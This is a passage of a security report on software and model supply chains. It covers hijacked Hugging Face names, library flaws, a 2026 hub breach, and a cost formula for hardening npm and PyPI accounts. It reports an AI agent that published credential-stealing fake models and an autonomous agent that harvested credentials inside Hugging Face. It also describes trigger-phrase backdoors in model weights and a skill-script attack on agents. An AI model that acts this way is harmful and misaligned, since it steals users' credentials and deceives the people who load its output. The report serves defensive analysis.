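Attackers can also publish under a familiar-looking name. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes fake Qwen2 repositories that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. One of the most popular contained no model. In November, the security company JFrog found that an AI agent had published fake models whose code stole credentials. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the hub showed no warning for one of them, but that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day and JFrog found no real victims.

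Abandoned names are more dangerous, because programs already load them. When an account's owner deletes it, somebody else can register the same name and upload a model under the old path. Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Unit 42, describe two versions of the problem:

- If the owner deleted the account along with its models, programs that load them stop working, which at least alerts their developers.
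- If the owner first transferred the models to another account, the hub redirects requests to the new location and everything seems fine. Once a stranger registers the old name, the redirect ends and the same programs load the stranger's files.

The researchers found several names that anyone could claim in each of the model catalogs of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. They registered one from each catalog, uploaded a test model, and gained access to the machine that the cloud service used to run it. They also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to such names. Google now checks its catalog daily for models whose owners have gone, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying risk remained.

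A ranking of accounts by reach would miss these names because the accounts no longer exist. Pinning to an exact commit should protect a program, since the stranger's repository wouldn't contain that commit and the load would fail. The hub could protect everyone by never letting anyone else register the name of a deleted account that had published a model.

### Flaws in the software and in the hub

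Loading libraries decide whether a model's custom code runs, so a bug in one can override the user's choice. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes three such flaws in Diffusers, a library best known for image generation. Any of them could let a malicious repository run code on a machine that loaded it. Earlier, in June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reported another flaw with the same result, possibly the one that CERT/CC found in Transformers. An attacker still has to get someone to load a malicious model, so these flaws make fake models and abandoned names more useful to attackers.

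In July 2026 attackers broke into Hugging Face itself. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processed uploads. From there, an autonomous AI agent collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Later that month, OpenAI revealed that its own models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models, and it found its published packages clean when it checked them. But Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the intruder may still have had the access to alter a package. The breach shows that outsiders can get into the hub's systems, but it doesn't show that they could have changed the models.

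### Detecting altered weights

A company can easily check whether a model file has changed by comparing its cryptographic fingerprint with that of a copy it has tested, because changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. A signature also shows who released the file. But Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer, whom Blizine quotes, says someone must first have established that the model is safe.

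Fingerprints don't help with derived models, because fine-tuning or compression changes the weights anyway. A company that doubts Gita's *support-mini* could compress *support* with the same software and settings, then compare the results or use its own version. It can't do this with Farid's fine-tuned model unless he has published his data and method, and even then the weights may not match exactly.

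Other methods test a model's ancestry. *Spanner* (2026) measures how closely two language models are related from their weights alone, even when their designs or tokenizers differ. This could expose false claims about a model's parent and reveal relationships that uploaders never declared. But confirming a model's ancestry doesn't show that it is safe, because a model descended from Qwen can still be poisoned.

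The hub's file scanners look for code, so they don't detect harmful behavior trained into a model's weights. If someone trained a model to write insecure programs whenever a certain phrase appeared in the request, a scanner for pickle code would find nothing, because the weights would be ordinary numbers. Testing the model's answers would reveal the problem only if a tester happened to use the phrase. Until a reliable test exists, the practical safeguard is to know who made the weights and to check that nobody has changed them since.

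### Which nodes to compare

The table ranks the nodes by how many users a malicious change could reach soon after release. The ranking does not account for how hard each node is to attack.

| Rank | Node | Who receives a malicious change | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hub | Anyone who loads a model from it | People with stored copies, and programs that check fingerprints |
| 2 | Loading libraries | Programs that install the new version, whichever model they use | Programs with a lockfile that holds an older version |
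| 3 | Publishers of popular base models | Programs that load the newest revision, directly or with an adapter, and new derivatives | Existing fine-tuned, merged and compressed models |
| 4 | Popular re-uploaders | People who download the file while it is up | People who already have the file |

The hub comes first because it serves every model, and an intruder with full control might even be able to send altered files to programs that request an exact commit. The loading libraries come second because they can affect programs that never contact the hub. Package reach applies to these libraries, as it does to the MCP development kits.

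Base-model publishers rank third and re-uploaders fourth, but this order is less certain. Re-uploaders lead in downloads of recent models, but many of their users keep the file on their own computers and never fetch it again. Base-model publishers have the small, old models that software fetches automatically, which probably gives them more live links. If programs pin those models or load them from a local store, the re-uploaders should move up. Hugging Face could check this in its logs by counting how often the same machine requests the newest revision of a model.

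Two results from package graphs do not hold for model hubs. A model's number of descendants, the equivalent of package reach, is a good guide to where an old flaw may have spread, but it greatly overstates the effect of a new malicious release. A program that loads a model also usually trusts only one or two publishing accounts for it, whereas the average npm package relied on 40 maintainers, so a company needs only an afternoon to list every model account it depends on.

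The mathematics of worms could still apply, because a malicious model could steal publishing credentials from the people who load it, much as npm worms do. None of the attacks described here spread from one hub account to another this way. If one did, the accounts to harden first would be those of people who both load many strangers' models and publish popular ones. The re-uploaders fit that description better than anyone else on the list.

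## Choosing which nodes to harden with a limited budget

The rankings of tool registries and model hubs order nodes by how many users a compromise would reach. Someone with a budget also needs to know how likely each compromise is, how much a protection would help and what it would cost. One score combines these:

priority = *p* × *w* × *e* ÷ *c*

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker takes over the node in a given year, *w* is the loss that would follow, *e* is the share of the expected loss that the protection removes, and *c* is the cost of the protection. The result is the loss prevented per dollar or per day of work. The formula keeps the reach term of the impact formula that Tsakpinis and colleagues applied to PyPI and adds terms for attacks and cost.

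The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the loss to reduce.
2. List the nodes that could cause it.
3. Weight each node's reach by use.
4. Estimate each node's chance of compromise.
5. Estimate what a protection would achieve and cost.
6. Rank the nodes by the formula.
7. Test the ranking against missing data.

### The loss, the nodes and their use

Defenders need a unit for measuring loss, and their choice affects which nodes they harden first. A registry might count the projects that install malicious code in a year, and a company might count agent sessions (single runs of an agent) that execute malicious code on a machine with credentials. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) gives the example of software for DNS and BGP, the systems that look up internet addresses and route traffic between networks. This software is clearly critical but may have fewer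 users than many popular projects. A funder worried about internet outages would put it near the top of the list, while a company counting agent sessions might leave it out.

Each line of the list should be something an attacker would have to take over separately, so an account that publishes 40 packages is one node. Directory listings that lead to the same code should also count as one node. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected 368,754 valid listings from 17 marketplaces and found only 124,267 different projects behind them. One Chinese marketplace had 134,905 listings, more than the total number of projects, so many of its entries almost certainly lead to the same code.

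To weight a node's reach by use, a company can count how many of its agent sessions each day do a fresh install of the node's code, and how many of those sessions run where credentials are stored. A registry doesn't have this data, so it has to rely on download counts despite their flaws.

### How likely a compromise is

Nobody appears to publish yearly chances of compromise for individual accounts. Two older studies looked for signs that an account is weak.

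Zahan and colleagues (2021), in *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, searched the public records of 1.63 million npm packages. Their clearest sign of a weak link is a maintainer's expired email domain. If Ana registered her npm account with an address at a domain she no longer pays for, a stranger can buy the domain, receive her mail and reset her password, unless she uses a second login factor. A registrar's bulk search suggested that 5,346 maintainer domains were for sale. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 2,818 maintainers with domains for sale, who owned 8,494 packages.

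Most of those packages had few dependents, but an attacker could narrow the search to popular packages that had gone two years without a change. These popular packages had 1,108 maintainer addresses, 15 of which had domains for sale. Control of those 15 addresses could have given an attacker access to 899 packages. A registry could freeze 15 accounts in an afternoon, so those accounts would rank very high on the formula even if their packages had modest reach.

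Install scripts help in screening new releases, but they do little to predict which honest maintainer attackers will target next, because attackers usually add the script themselves when they publish. The scripts appeared in 2.2% of packages but in 93.9% of 3,635 known malicious ones, so they were about 43 times as common in malicious packages as in packages overall. If one package in 1,000 were malicious, finding an install script in a package would raise the chance that it is malicious from 0.1% to about 4%.

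Inactivity is too common to separate accounts well. By the same two-year test, 58.7% of packages were inactive, as were 38% of the 14,892 most popular. Inactivity may also raise some risks and lower others. Nobody may notice a strange release from an abandoned account, but a maintainer who has stopped working also installs fewer packages that could carry a worm.

Zahan and colleagues surveyed 470 npm developers, and more than half agreed that these three signs mark a weak link. Fewer than 20% agreed that having many maintainers does, and one commented that it was fine as long as they were people you know. But each extra account adds to the chance that one will be stolen, which supports the researchers' view that it is a sign of weakness. They found 421 popular packages with an average of 34.6 maintainers. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a package with that many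 maintainers would have about a 3.4% chance of losing at least one.

The other study, Bellon's *The Impact of Maintainers on Package Ecosystem Security*, looked for leaked passwords by checking maintainers' email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a public index of data breaches, in the summer of 2020. Among maintainers of the 100 most depended-on packages, 86% on npm, 78% on PyPI and 74% on Rust's registry appeared in at least one breach. Because most top maintainers appear in a breach, this can't be used to rank them, and a leaked password matters only if its owner still uses it. Password reuse was once a serious problem, though. In an earlier test that Bellon cites, a researcher gained publishing access to 14% of npm packages through weak and reused passwords.

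Both studies predate the rules that now require many maintainers to use two-factor authentication. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 relied more on stolen tokens and unsafe workflows, which neither study measured. The table combines evidence from the studies and the attacks.

| Sign | What it adds to the estimate |
|---|---|
| Expired email domain and no second login factor | Raises it sharply |
| Token that can publish without a second factor | Raises it, because worms search for these tokens |
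| Workflow that runs strangers' code | Raises it, as at PostHog and TanStack |
| Many accounts that can publish | Adds each account's chance |
| Password in an old breach | Little |
| No release for two years | Unclear |
| Install script | Little about the account |

These signs help rank accounts, but the formula also requires a rough estimate of how likely an attack is. Since September 2025, attackers have released malicious versions of at least four very popular sets of npm packages: axios, TanStack, *keyv* with its sibling packages, and 18 packages by Josh Junon, who fell for a phishing message. SecurityWeek put the downloads of Junon's packages at over 2.5 billion a week. Four attacks in this period works out to about three a year. In 2018, npm had 391 maintainers who each reached more than 10,000 packages. The yearly chance of such an attack is about 0.8% per account if that group is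 still the same size, or 0.15% if it has grown to 2,000.

The figure must be lower for ordinary accounts. The survey sample of Zahan and colleagues implies that npm had about 474,000 maintainers in 2021. Even if attackers compromised 200 accounts a year, which is a guess, the average account's chance of being compromised that year would be about 0.04%. Estimates this rough can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.05% chance, but not 0.3% from 0.4%.

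### What a protection achieves and costs

Most protections block only some of the routes into an account, so *e* is usually below 1. The cost of a protection includes other people's time. In explaining its login rules, PyPI (2023) counted the hardware key or app that each user needs and the work of helping people who lock themselves out.

Sometimes the cheapest protection is to stop using the node. Tang and colleagues estimate that 98.5% of MCP tools have at least one alternative that does the same job, and 74.1% have 20 or more. A company that depends on a poorly run email tool can probably replace it. It can't replace every tool this way, because nearly a quarter of the functions they identified have only one tool.

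Now compare two imaginary accounts:

- The larger has a 0.5% chance of compromise and would expose 10,000 agent sessions. A $2,000 protection removes 80% of the risk, which prevents 40 exposed sessions a year, or 0.02 per dollar.
- The smaller has a 2% chance and would expose 1,500 sessions. A $200 protection removes half of the risk, which prevents 15 sessions, or 0.075 per dollar.

The smaller account ranks higher, but with a budget of $2,000, protecting it leaves $1,800, which is too little to protect the larger one. Protecting only the larger account would prevent 40 exposed sessions instead of 15. Anyone working down a ranked list should therefore compare the result with the best single purchase they can afford. If the gains from each purchase can be added together, the better of these two options achieves at least half of what the best possible combination would.

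### Two protections for 100 projects

The gains from protecting different accounts don't simply add up when several accounts can harm the same project. Suppose a registry has 100 projects and three publishing accounts. Account A is upstream of projects 1 to 60, B of projects 1 to 55, and C of projects 61 to 90. Each account has an independent 1% chance a year of being taken over by attackers, and the registry can fully protect two of them.

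Without protection, projects 1 to 55 each have a 1.99% chance of compromise (1 − 0.99²), because compromising either A or B is enough. That gives 1.09 expected compromised projects a year. Projects 56 to 60 add 0.05 and projects 61 to 90 add 0.30, for a total of 1.44.

| Accounts protected | Expected compromised projects a year | The same if A's chance is 0.2% | Projects with any upstream account protected | Projects with every upstream account protected |
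|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 60 | 60 |
| A and C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 90 | 35 |
| B and C | 0.60 | 0.12 | 85 | 30 |

If A, B and C are equally likely to be attacked, A and B are the best pair to harden. A and C together cover 90 projects, but 55 of those are still open to an attack through B.

A and B are also the best pair if the registry counts only projects whose upstream accounts are all protected, with 60 such projects. But a registry that picks the best next account each time would not find that pair. It would choose C first, because C fully protects 30 projects on its own, while A protects five and B protects none. It would then choose A, because B adds nothing until A is protected, and end up with 35. Using expected loss avoids this problem, because protecting B removes B's share of the risk whether or not A is protected. Protecting A first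 saves 0.59 projects a year, and adding B saves another 0.55.

Scoring the accounts separately works well here too. Multiplying each account's chance of compromise by its reach gives 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.30 for C. The sum, 1.45, is close to the exact total because A and B are rarely compromised in the same year.

Now suppose A's maintainer already uses a hardware key and careful workflows, which lowers A's chance to 0.2%. A's chance times reach falls to 0.12, so B now comes first, then C, and A comes last despite having the greatest reach. Protecting B and C leaves 0.12 expected compromised projects.

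### Why protecting 20 accounts does not halve the risk

An attacker can harm a project through any one of the accounts upstream of it, so a defender has to protect all of them to make the project safe. An attacker who holds A gains nothing by also taking B, because A already reaches B's 55 projects, but protecting B still helps a defender a lot after A is protected.

This explains why Zimmermann and colleagues found that 20 maintainers could reach more than half of npm, but npm would have to vet about 140 to halve the average number of maintainers a package trusts.

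The effect on risk follows from the number of trusted maintainers. If each account has a 0.1% chance of compromise a year, a package that trusts *n* maintainers has a chance of

1 − 0.999ⁿ

| Maintainers vetted | Maintainers an average package still trusts | Yearly chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 3.9% |
| About 140 | 20 | 2.0% |
| About 600 | 5 | 0.5% |

When the chances are this small, halving the number of trusted maintainers almost exactly halves the risk. The figures in the table hold only if vetting works perfectly. If it removes only 75% of an account's risk, vetting 140 maintainers lowers the chance to about 2.5% instead of 2.0%.

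Choosing the group that reaches the most packages is a known hard problem called maximum coverage. Zimmermann and colleagues used a shortcut, repeatedly adding the maintainer who reaches the most additional packages, which always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The shortcut has no such guarantee when the goal is to maximize the number of fully protected projects, and it went wrong in the example.

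### Attackers who move, and accounts that fall together

The example assumes that C's chance stays at 1% after the registry protects A and B, but attackers who can't get into A or B may try C instead. Suppose a single attacker always targets the unprotected account with the greatest reach and succeeds 3% of the time. With no accounts protected, the attacker targets A, and the expected loss is 1.80 projects a year. With A and B protected, the attacker targets C, and the loss is 0.90. A and B are still the best pair to protect, but protecting them now halves the loss, compared with a 79% cut when attackers did not move. Protecting A and C reduces the loss only to 1.65, and protecting B and C leaves it at 1.80.

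Real attackers probably fall between these two cases, since the npm waves began at obscure packages as well as at *keyv*. A defender can calculate the loss in both cases and prefer nodes that rank high in each. It also helps to stop hardening one account once others offer attackers more for the same effort.

One attack can also compromise several accounts. Suppose A and B belong to colleagues who share a build system, so any attack that compromises one also compromises the other. The expected loss without protection is then 0.90. Protecting A alone reduces it by only 0.05, because B still exposes 55 of the same projects. Protecting B alone doesn't reduce it, and protecting C alone reduces it by 0.30. Someone choosing one account at a time would again pick C and then A, leaving an expected loss of 0.55, whereas protecting A and B together would leave 0.30. Accounts that share a machine, a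 workflow or an administrator should therefore be a single item on the list, with one combined cost.

A shared cause also makes the worst year more likely. If the three accounts are compromised independently, an attacker takes both A and C, and with them 90 projects, about once in 10,000 years. If one phishing campaign would fool all three owners, this happens once in 100 years. In one such campaign, SecurityWeek reported, attackers posing as npm poisoned packages with over 30 million weekly downloads in July 2025, two months before the message that fooled Junon. A funder who cares most about disasters should give extra weight to protections that stop a whole campaign.

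### Testing the ranking against missing data

The formula's inputs will be incomplete, so the last step is to find out which parts of the ranking would stay the same with better data.

For example, Tounoussi and colleagues could match only 65% of their MCP configuration entries to a known server. They looked in only twelve standard file locations, and one of their matching rules can pick the wrong server, though they have not yet measured how often. An entry in a file also doesn't show that anyone uses the server.

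Suppose one server has 200 matched entries and another has 100. If matching finds between 50% and 80% of any server's entries, the first really has 250 to 400 entries and the second 125 to 200. The ranges don't overlap, so ranking the first server higher is correct. If the second server had 150 matched entries, its range would be 188 to 300, which overlaps the first server's, so the ranking could be wrong.

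The same test works for the chance of compromise. An analyst can rank the nodes with each estimate tripled, rank them again with it divided by three, and see which nodes cross the budget cutoff. A node that stays above the cutoff in every run is a sound choice. For nodes that keep crossing it, better data may be more useful than hardening, and a phone call to a maintainer is often enough to get it.

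Tsakpinis and colleagues had to leave 26 PyPI packages off their list because the packages didn't link to their source code. These packages have about as much reach as the ones selected, so anyone using the list should add them by hand. Majeed and colleagues point out that there is no vulnerability database for MCP servers, so a server with no reported flaws may simply be one that nobody has checked.

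### How registries and foundations choose

Registries faced this choice when deciding who must use two-factor authentication (2FA). GitHub widened its npm requirement in three steps during 2022, described in its posts *Top-100 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022), *Top-500 npm package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022) and *High-impact package maintainers now require 2FA* (2022). PyPI started with its most downloaded projects, and Vumetric's *PyPI mandates 2FA for critical projects, developer pushes back* (2022) gives the size of that group.

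| Date | Registry | Whose maintainers had to use a second factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | npm | The 100 packages with the most dependents |
| May 2022 | npm | The 500 packages with the most dependents |
| July 2022 (announced) | PyPI | The top 1% of projects by downloads (3,818 projects, 8,218 accounts) |
| November 2022 | npm | Packages with over 1 million weekly downloads or over 500 dependents |
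| January 2024 | PyPI | Every project |

The formula gives a cut-off by downloads if every account is equally likely to be compromised and costs the same to protect. Such a cut-off was a reasonable start, but it misses accounts whose importance is spread over many packages. An account with 20 packages, each with 900,000 weekly downloads and no more than 500 dependents, would fall outside npm's November rule despite its 18 million weekly downloads in total. The rule would cover the maintainer of *keyv* but probably not the maintainer of the much smaller Tensorlake package.

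PyPI's later change shows how the other terms matter. PyPI had limited the rule to the top 1% partly because it feared the burden on maintainers and on its own small team. Some maintainers did object, and one deleted his package *atomicwrites* from PyPI. To ease the burden, PyPI offered 4,000 free hardware keys (PyPI, 2024). The burden fell over the next year because trusted publishing had made releases easier, GitHub was planning the same requirement for its own users, and PyPI had funding for a security engineer. PyPI also expected fewer account thefts to save staff time.

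PyPI also argued that attackers don't care whether they reach a victim through a popular project or an obscure one, and that if the victim is a developer, their own projects are then at risk. Package worms are dangerous for the same reason. The 2023 plan left out accounts with no projects because they can't harm anyone else, so their *w* in the formula is zero.

Foundations use broader measures. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) rates projects from 0 to 1 with OpenSSF's *criticality score*, and Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* uses the score to choose which outside projects to track. The score combines ten signals:

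*C* = (1 ÷ Σ*α*ᵢ) × Σ *α*ᵢ × log(1 + *S*ᵢ) ÷ log(1 + max(*S*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ))

Here *S*ᵢ is a project's value for a signal, *T*ᵢ is the level at which the signal counts fully, and *α*ᵢ is its weight. The numbers of contributors and dependents have the largest weights, 2 each. Other signals include the project's age, recent commits and activity on reported issues. OpenSSF estimates dependents by counting how often other projects' commit messages mention the project, a method it calls "hack-ish".

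The logarithms make the score a poor guide to reach. The Linux Foundation's worked example, a busy project with 4,000 contributors and 39,830 mentions, scores about 0.84. Raising its mentions more than twelvefold, to 500,000, would add only 0.04. By the same formula, a ten-year-old library with 500,000 mentions but one contributor, no change for two years and no recent releases or issues scores about 0.29. A ranking by reach would put this kind of small, widely used package near the top, but the score favors large, active projects.

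The score also does not measure account security. OpenSSF separately runs Scorecard, its security-rating tool, every week on the million projects with the most direct dependencies. A funder could take reach from a dependency graph and use Scorecard's results to help estimate *p*.

We don't know which rule works best in practice. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* quotes OpenSSF describing its evaluation of past grants as "largely anecdotal".

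### Four kinds of node on one scale

Each kind of node has its own measure of size, such as weekly downloads for a maintainer's packages, the share of applications that use a development kit, or the number of servers or models on a platform. A defender has to convert these figures into a common measure of loss to compare them.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and counts the sessions that a compromise would expose. Each day, 300 sessions freshly install a certain maintainer's packages, 600 install a development kit, 200 use servers on a hosting platform, and 50 load a model by name from a hub. A bad package stays up for six hours, while a bad server or model goes unnoticed for three days. Every number here is assumed, including the chances, effects and costs in the table.

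| Node | Yearly chance | Sessions exposed | Expected sessions a year | Share of risk the protection removes | Days of work | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | 0.2% | 150 | 0.30 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Hosting platform | 0.5% | 600 | 3.00 | 80% | 5 | 0.48 |
| Development kit | 0.2% | 150 | 0.30 | 90% | 1 | 0.27 |
| Maintainer | 0.5% | 75 | 0.38 | 90% | 2 | 0.17 |

The platform accounts for most of the expected loss, but the hub comes first because the company can harden it in half a day, for example by keeping its own copies of the few models it uses. With six days, the company could harden both.

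The order depends heavily on how long a compromise goes unnoticed. If the company learned of a bad hosted server within six hours, the platform's exposed sessions would fall from 600 to 50 and its priority from 0.48 to 0.04, which would put it last. Published incident reports give removal times for packages, but there is no comparable record for hosted servers. The order also depends on the company's own use, which is easier to measure. If only ten sessions a day loaded a model, the hub's priority would drop to 0.11, below the maintainer's.

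A foundation would rank the same four nodes differently, because the effect of a protection depends on who pays for it. The foundation has little influence over how Hugging Face or Smithery secures its systems, so its *e* for both is close to zero. It can pay to secure the accounts that publish a development kit, and one such project would help many servers and applications. The same applies to some less visible packages. Guo and colleagues found that many MCP servers check their inputs with *pydantic*, in Python, or *zod*, in TypeScript. A foundation that lists the development kits should list those two libraries beside them.

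## Choosing protections and checking that they work

The priority formula requires an estimate of how much risk a protection removes. The hypothetical company assumed 80% or 90%, but real protections seldom come with such a figure. Registries announce what a new protection should block, and evidence of what gets past it usually comes later, from an attack.

| Protection | What it blocks | Who has to act | What gets past it |
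|---|---|---|---|
| Passkeys and hardware keys | Fake login pages | Each maintainer | Stolen tokens, weak account recovery |
| Trusted publishing | Theft of stored publishing tokens | Each project, once | Takeover of the source repository or its workflow |
| Human approval of releases | Releases that only a workflow has authorized | A maintainer, at every release | Malware in a release the approver expects |
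| Provenance records | Releases built in the wrong place | Whoever checks the records | Malware from the approved workflow |
| Blocked install scripts | Code that runs during installation | Projects that need such scripts | Code that runs when a program loads the package |
| Registry scanning | Malware that resembles known malware | The registry | New or dormant malware |
| Cooldowns | Bad releases that someone finds quickly | Whoever installs | Malware that stays hidden longer than the wait |
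| Lockfiles | Unplanned changes of version | Each project | The first install, and packages run through `npx` |
| Agent environments without publishing credentials | A worm's next step | Companies that run agents | Theft of anything else in the environment |
| Audits and paid maintainer time | Flaws and unsafe habits in chosen packages | The funder and the maintainer | Whatever changes after the money stops |

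### Logging in and recovering an account

A fake login page can pass a typed one-time code to the real site within seconds. A passkey or hardware key works only at the site where its owner registered it, so the fake page gets nothing it can use. Either one would probably have stopped the phishing of Josh Junon in September 2025. Each maintainer needs one device, and people who lose theirs need some help. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) tells maintainers to use passkeys for new second-factor setups, but only suggests that those who already use one-time codes switch.

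Attackers can get around a strong login through account recovery. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) summarizes a discussion in which one commenter described buying the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. He could then have reset the password and shipped code to about 70,000 companies. He argued that npm's 72-hour freeze on changed accounts would not help in such a case, presumably because the real owner no longer reads that mailbox. Another commenter wanted a 30-day freeze, since maintainers travel and attackers favor Fridays. A third proposed measuring how long maintainers of compromised projects take to respond and setting the freeze slightly longer. This is the best of the suggestions, but nobody appears to have measured those response times.

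Some npm tokens also bypass two-factor authentication, and worms search for them. GitHub expects to block direct publishing with these tokens around January 2027. Until then, a maintainer who logs in with a hardware key can still lose control of every package if a worm finds one of these tokens in a forgotten file.

### Publishing without a stored token

Trusted publishing removes the need for that token. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

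Trusted publishing might have stopped about six of the 12 credential thefts described earlier, because those involved only a publishing token. But many top packages don't use it. getcommit.dev's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* lists minimatch, with 613 million weekly downloads, and glob, with 360 million, among the exposed packages. Each has a single npm publisher. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledged that until September 2026 a package could have only one approved workflow, and that some maintainers kept a long-lived token for their other releases.

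Trusted publishing also had a serious flaw. npm identified each approved repository by its name, such as *ana/strings*, although GitHub's identity token included permanent ID numbers for the repository and its owner. When a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted a repository, the old name could become available. Anyone could then register it, add a workflow file with the right file name, and receive a credential to publish the package.

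*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom Security found more than 1,500 packages open to this attack and carried it out on a package of its own. The exposed packages have more than a million downloads a month in total, an average of about 700 each, so a ranking by reach would have missed nearly all of them.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On October 2, GitHub announced a change to address it. An approved configuration now expires after 48 hours if it has not published anything, and the first successful release ties the package to the repository's permanent identity. GitHub has not said whether the change covers configurations that had already published, and nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. A maintainer who has ever moved a repository should probably delete the old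 configuration, create a new one and publish from it within 48 hours.

### Malicious releases with valid records

npm creates a provenance record automatically for every package released through trusted publishing, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). Someone who checks the record can spot a release that a thief built on a laptop, because the record is missing or shows the wrong source. In Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about JavaScript, the author points out that provenance shows where a release came from but not whether the person behind it was in control of their account.

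Between May and October 2026, at least five attacks published malware with valid provenance. TanStack's 84 malicious versions carried valid provenance in May (Anderson, 2026), as did ChainDrop's first releases in August and Tensorlake's in October. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK linked another such package to the GHAPPIER campaign in September.

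In the fifth case, at Red Hat, the attackers took over one employee's GitHub account on or before June 1 and used it to compromise at least 32 packages with about 80,000 weekly downloads, according to Unit 42. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they added a fake release workflow to temporary branches, which are side copies of the code. The workflow obtained npm credentials and published the worm. The project's main branch was protected against unreviewed changes, but this didn't stop the attack because the attackers never changed that branch.

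Attackers can therefore compromise a package even when its npm account is protected. The Red Hat attackers did not need an npm password, a stored token or a second factor. An estimate of a package's chance of compromise has to cover everything that can cause a release, including GitHub accounts, workflow files on any branch, shared build caches and old repository names. Trusted publishing moves the risk from the npm token to these places, so it helps only if they are harder to attack than the token.

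Human approval covers part of the gap. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second factor. Since September, the maintainer can approve it only after npm's malware scan has finished. An attacker who takes over the workflow must therefore also get past the maintainer's login. At Red Hat, the malicious versions would have remained unpublished unless the attackers also controlled an approver's npm login.

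Requiring approval interrupts the maintainer once per release. A maintainer who publishes monthly will notice a version that nobody planned, but one who publishes five times a day may approve it out of habit. No one appears to have measured how often approvers catch a bad release.

### On the machine that installs

Blocking install scripts targets the method that most known malware uses. *Cutting the Gordian Knot (2026)* reports 219 newly found malicious packages on PyPI, of which 94.4% attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program imported them. Attackers on npm have already adapted. Socket describes waves of attacks that used a file called *binding.gyp* to make npm start a build even though the package listed no script, so scanners that watched only the script fields missed it. npm 12 blocks these builds too, but malware can still run when a program loads the package.

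Projects that need scripts have to approve them, and npm saves the approvals in the project's `package.json`. A coding agent can usually edit that file, so a person should review any change to the approvals.

Lockfiles protect existing projects from unexpected version changes, but updates then have to be made deliberately. Only 44% of the GitHub repositories that He and colleagues studied had a lockfile in the shared code. Pinning direct dependencies to exact versions is a poor substitute. npm normally merges duplicate packages, and exact versions make merging harder, so npm installs extra copies that bring in more floating dependencies. In their model, pinning every direct dependency leaves a project of 50 packages with about 17% fewer floating dependencies, but a project of 1,000 with about 6% more. Pinning starts to increase the number of floating dependencies at around 498 packages, and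 26% of the repositories were larger than that.

Pinning matters even more for the scripts inside skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* describes a demonstration in which a harmless script required a package without specifying a version. The attacker could publish a malicious version after reviewers had approved the skill, and the next run would fetch it. Pinning an exact version prevents this attack with almost no effort.

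Isolation matters because agents install so many packages. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that Bloom stopped one customer's agent as it tried to install an affected package.

No published test seems to show how much isolation slows a worm, but the earlier example gives an idea. Ben's systems made ten fresh installs a day and had a 92% chance of picking up a bad release that was available for six hours. If nine of those ten installs run in environments without publishing credentials, the chance that the malware runs where it can reach one falls to 22%. It can still steal source code or other keys from the isolated environments. The main drawback is that agents can no longer publish,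 so a person or a separate workflow has to.

### What scanners find

Registry scanning protects everyone who installs from the registry, including people who don't know about the scanning. Three studies of PyPI suggest that it is affordable.

| Study | Packages scanned | Malicious packages found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard (2025)* | 64,348 in about five weeks | 113 | 31 |
| *One Detector Fits All (2025)* | 91,949 in 37 days | About 2.5 a day | About 2 a day |
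| *Cutting the Gordian Knot* | Not comparable | 219 | Not comparable |

PyPI's staff could review four or five alerts a day. Computing time is not a serious obstacle either. The scanner in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* averages 34 seconds per package, so one machine running around the clock could just keep up with about 2,500 packages a day.

These figures don't show how much malware the scanners missed, because nobody has a full list of it. *CHASE (2026)* mentions a PyPI package that stole cloud credentials from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads. Datadog warns that rule-based scanners catch an attack only if someone has written a rule for its traces.

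Removing a malicious package from the registry doesn't remove copies elsewhere. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages still available on mirrors of PyPI. A company whose agents install through a mirror should check that the mirror also deletes what PyPI deletes.

### What registries and funders have required and paid for

The two-factor rules began with npm's top 100 packages in February 2022 and reached every PyPI project by January 2024. Since then, GitHub has focused on tokens, workflows and default settings.

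| Date | Change at npm or GitHub | Optional? |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Trusted publishing | Yes |
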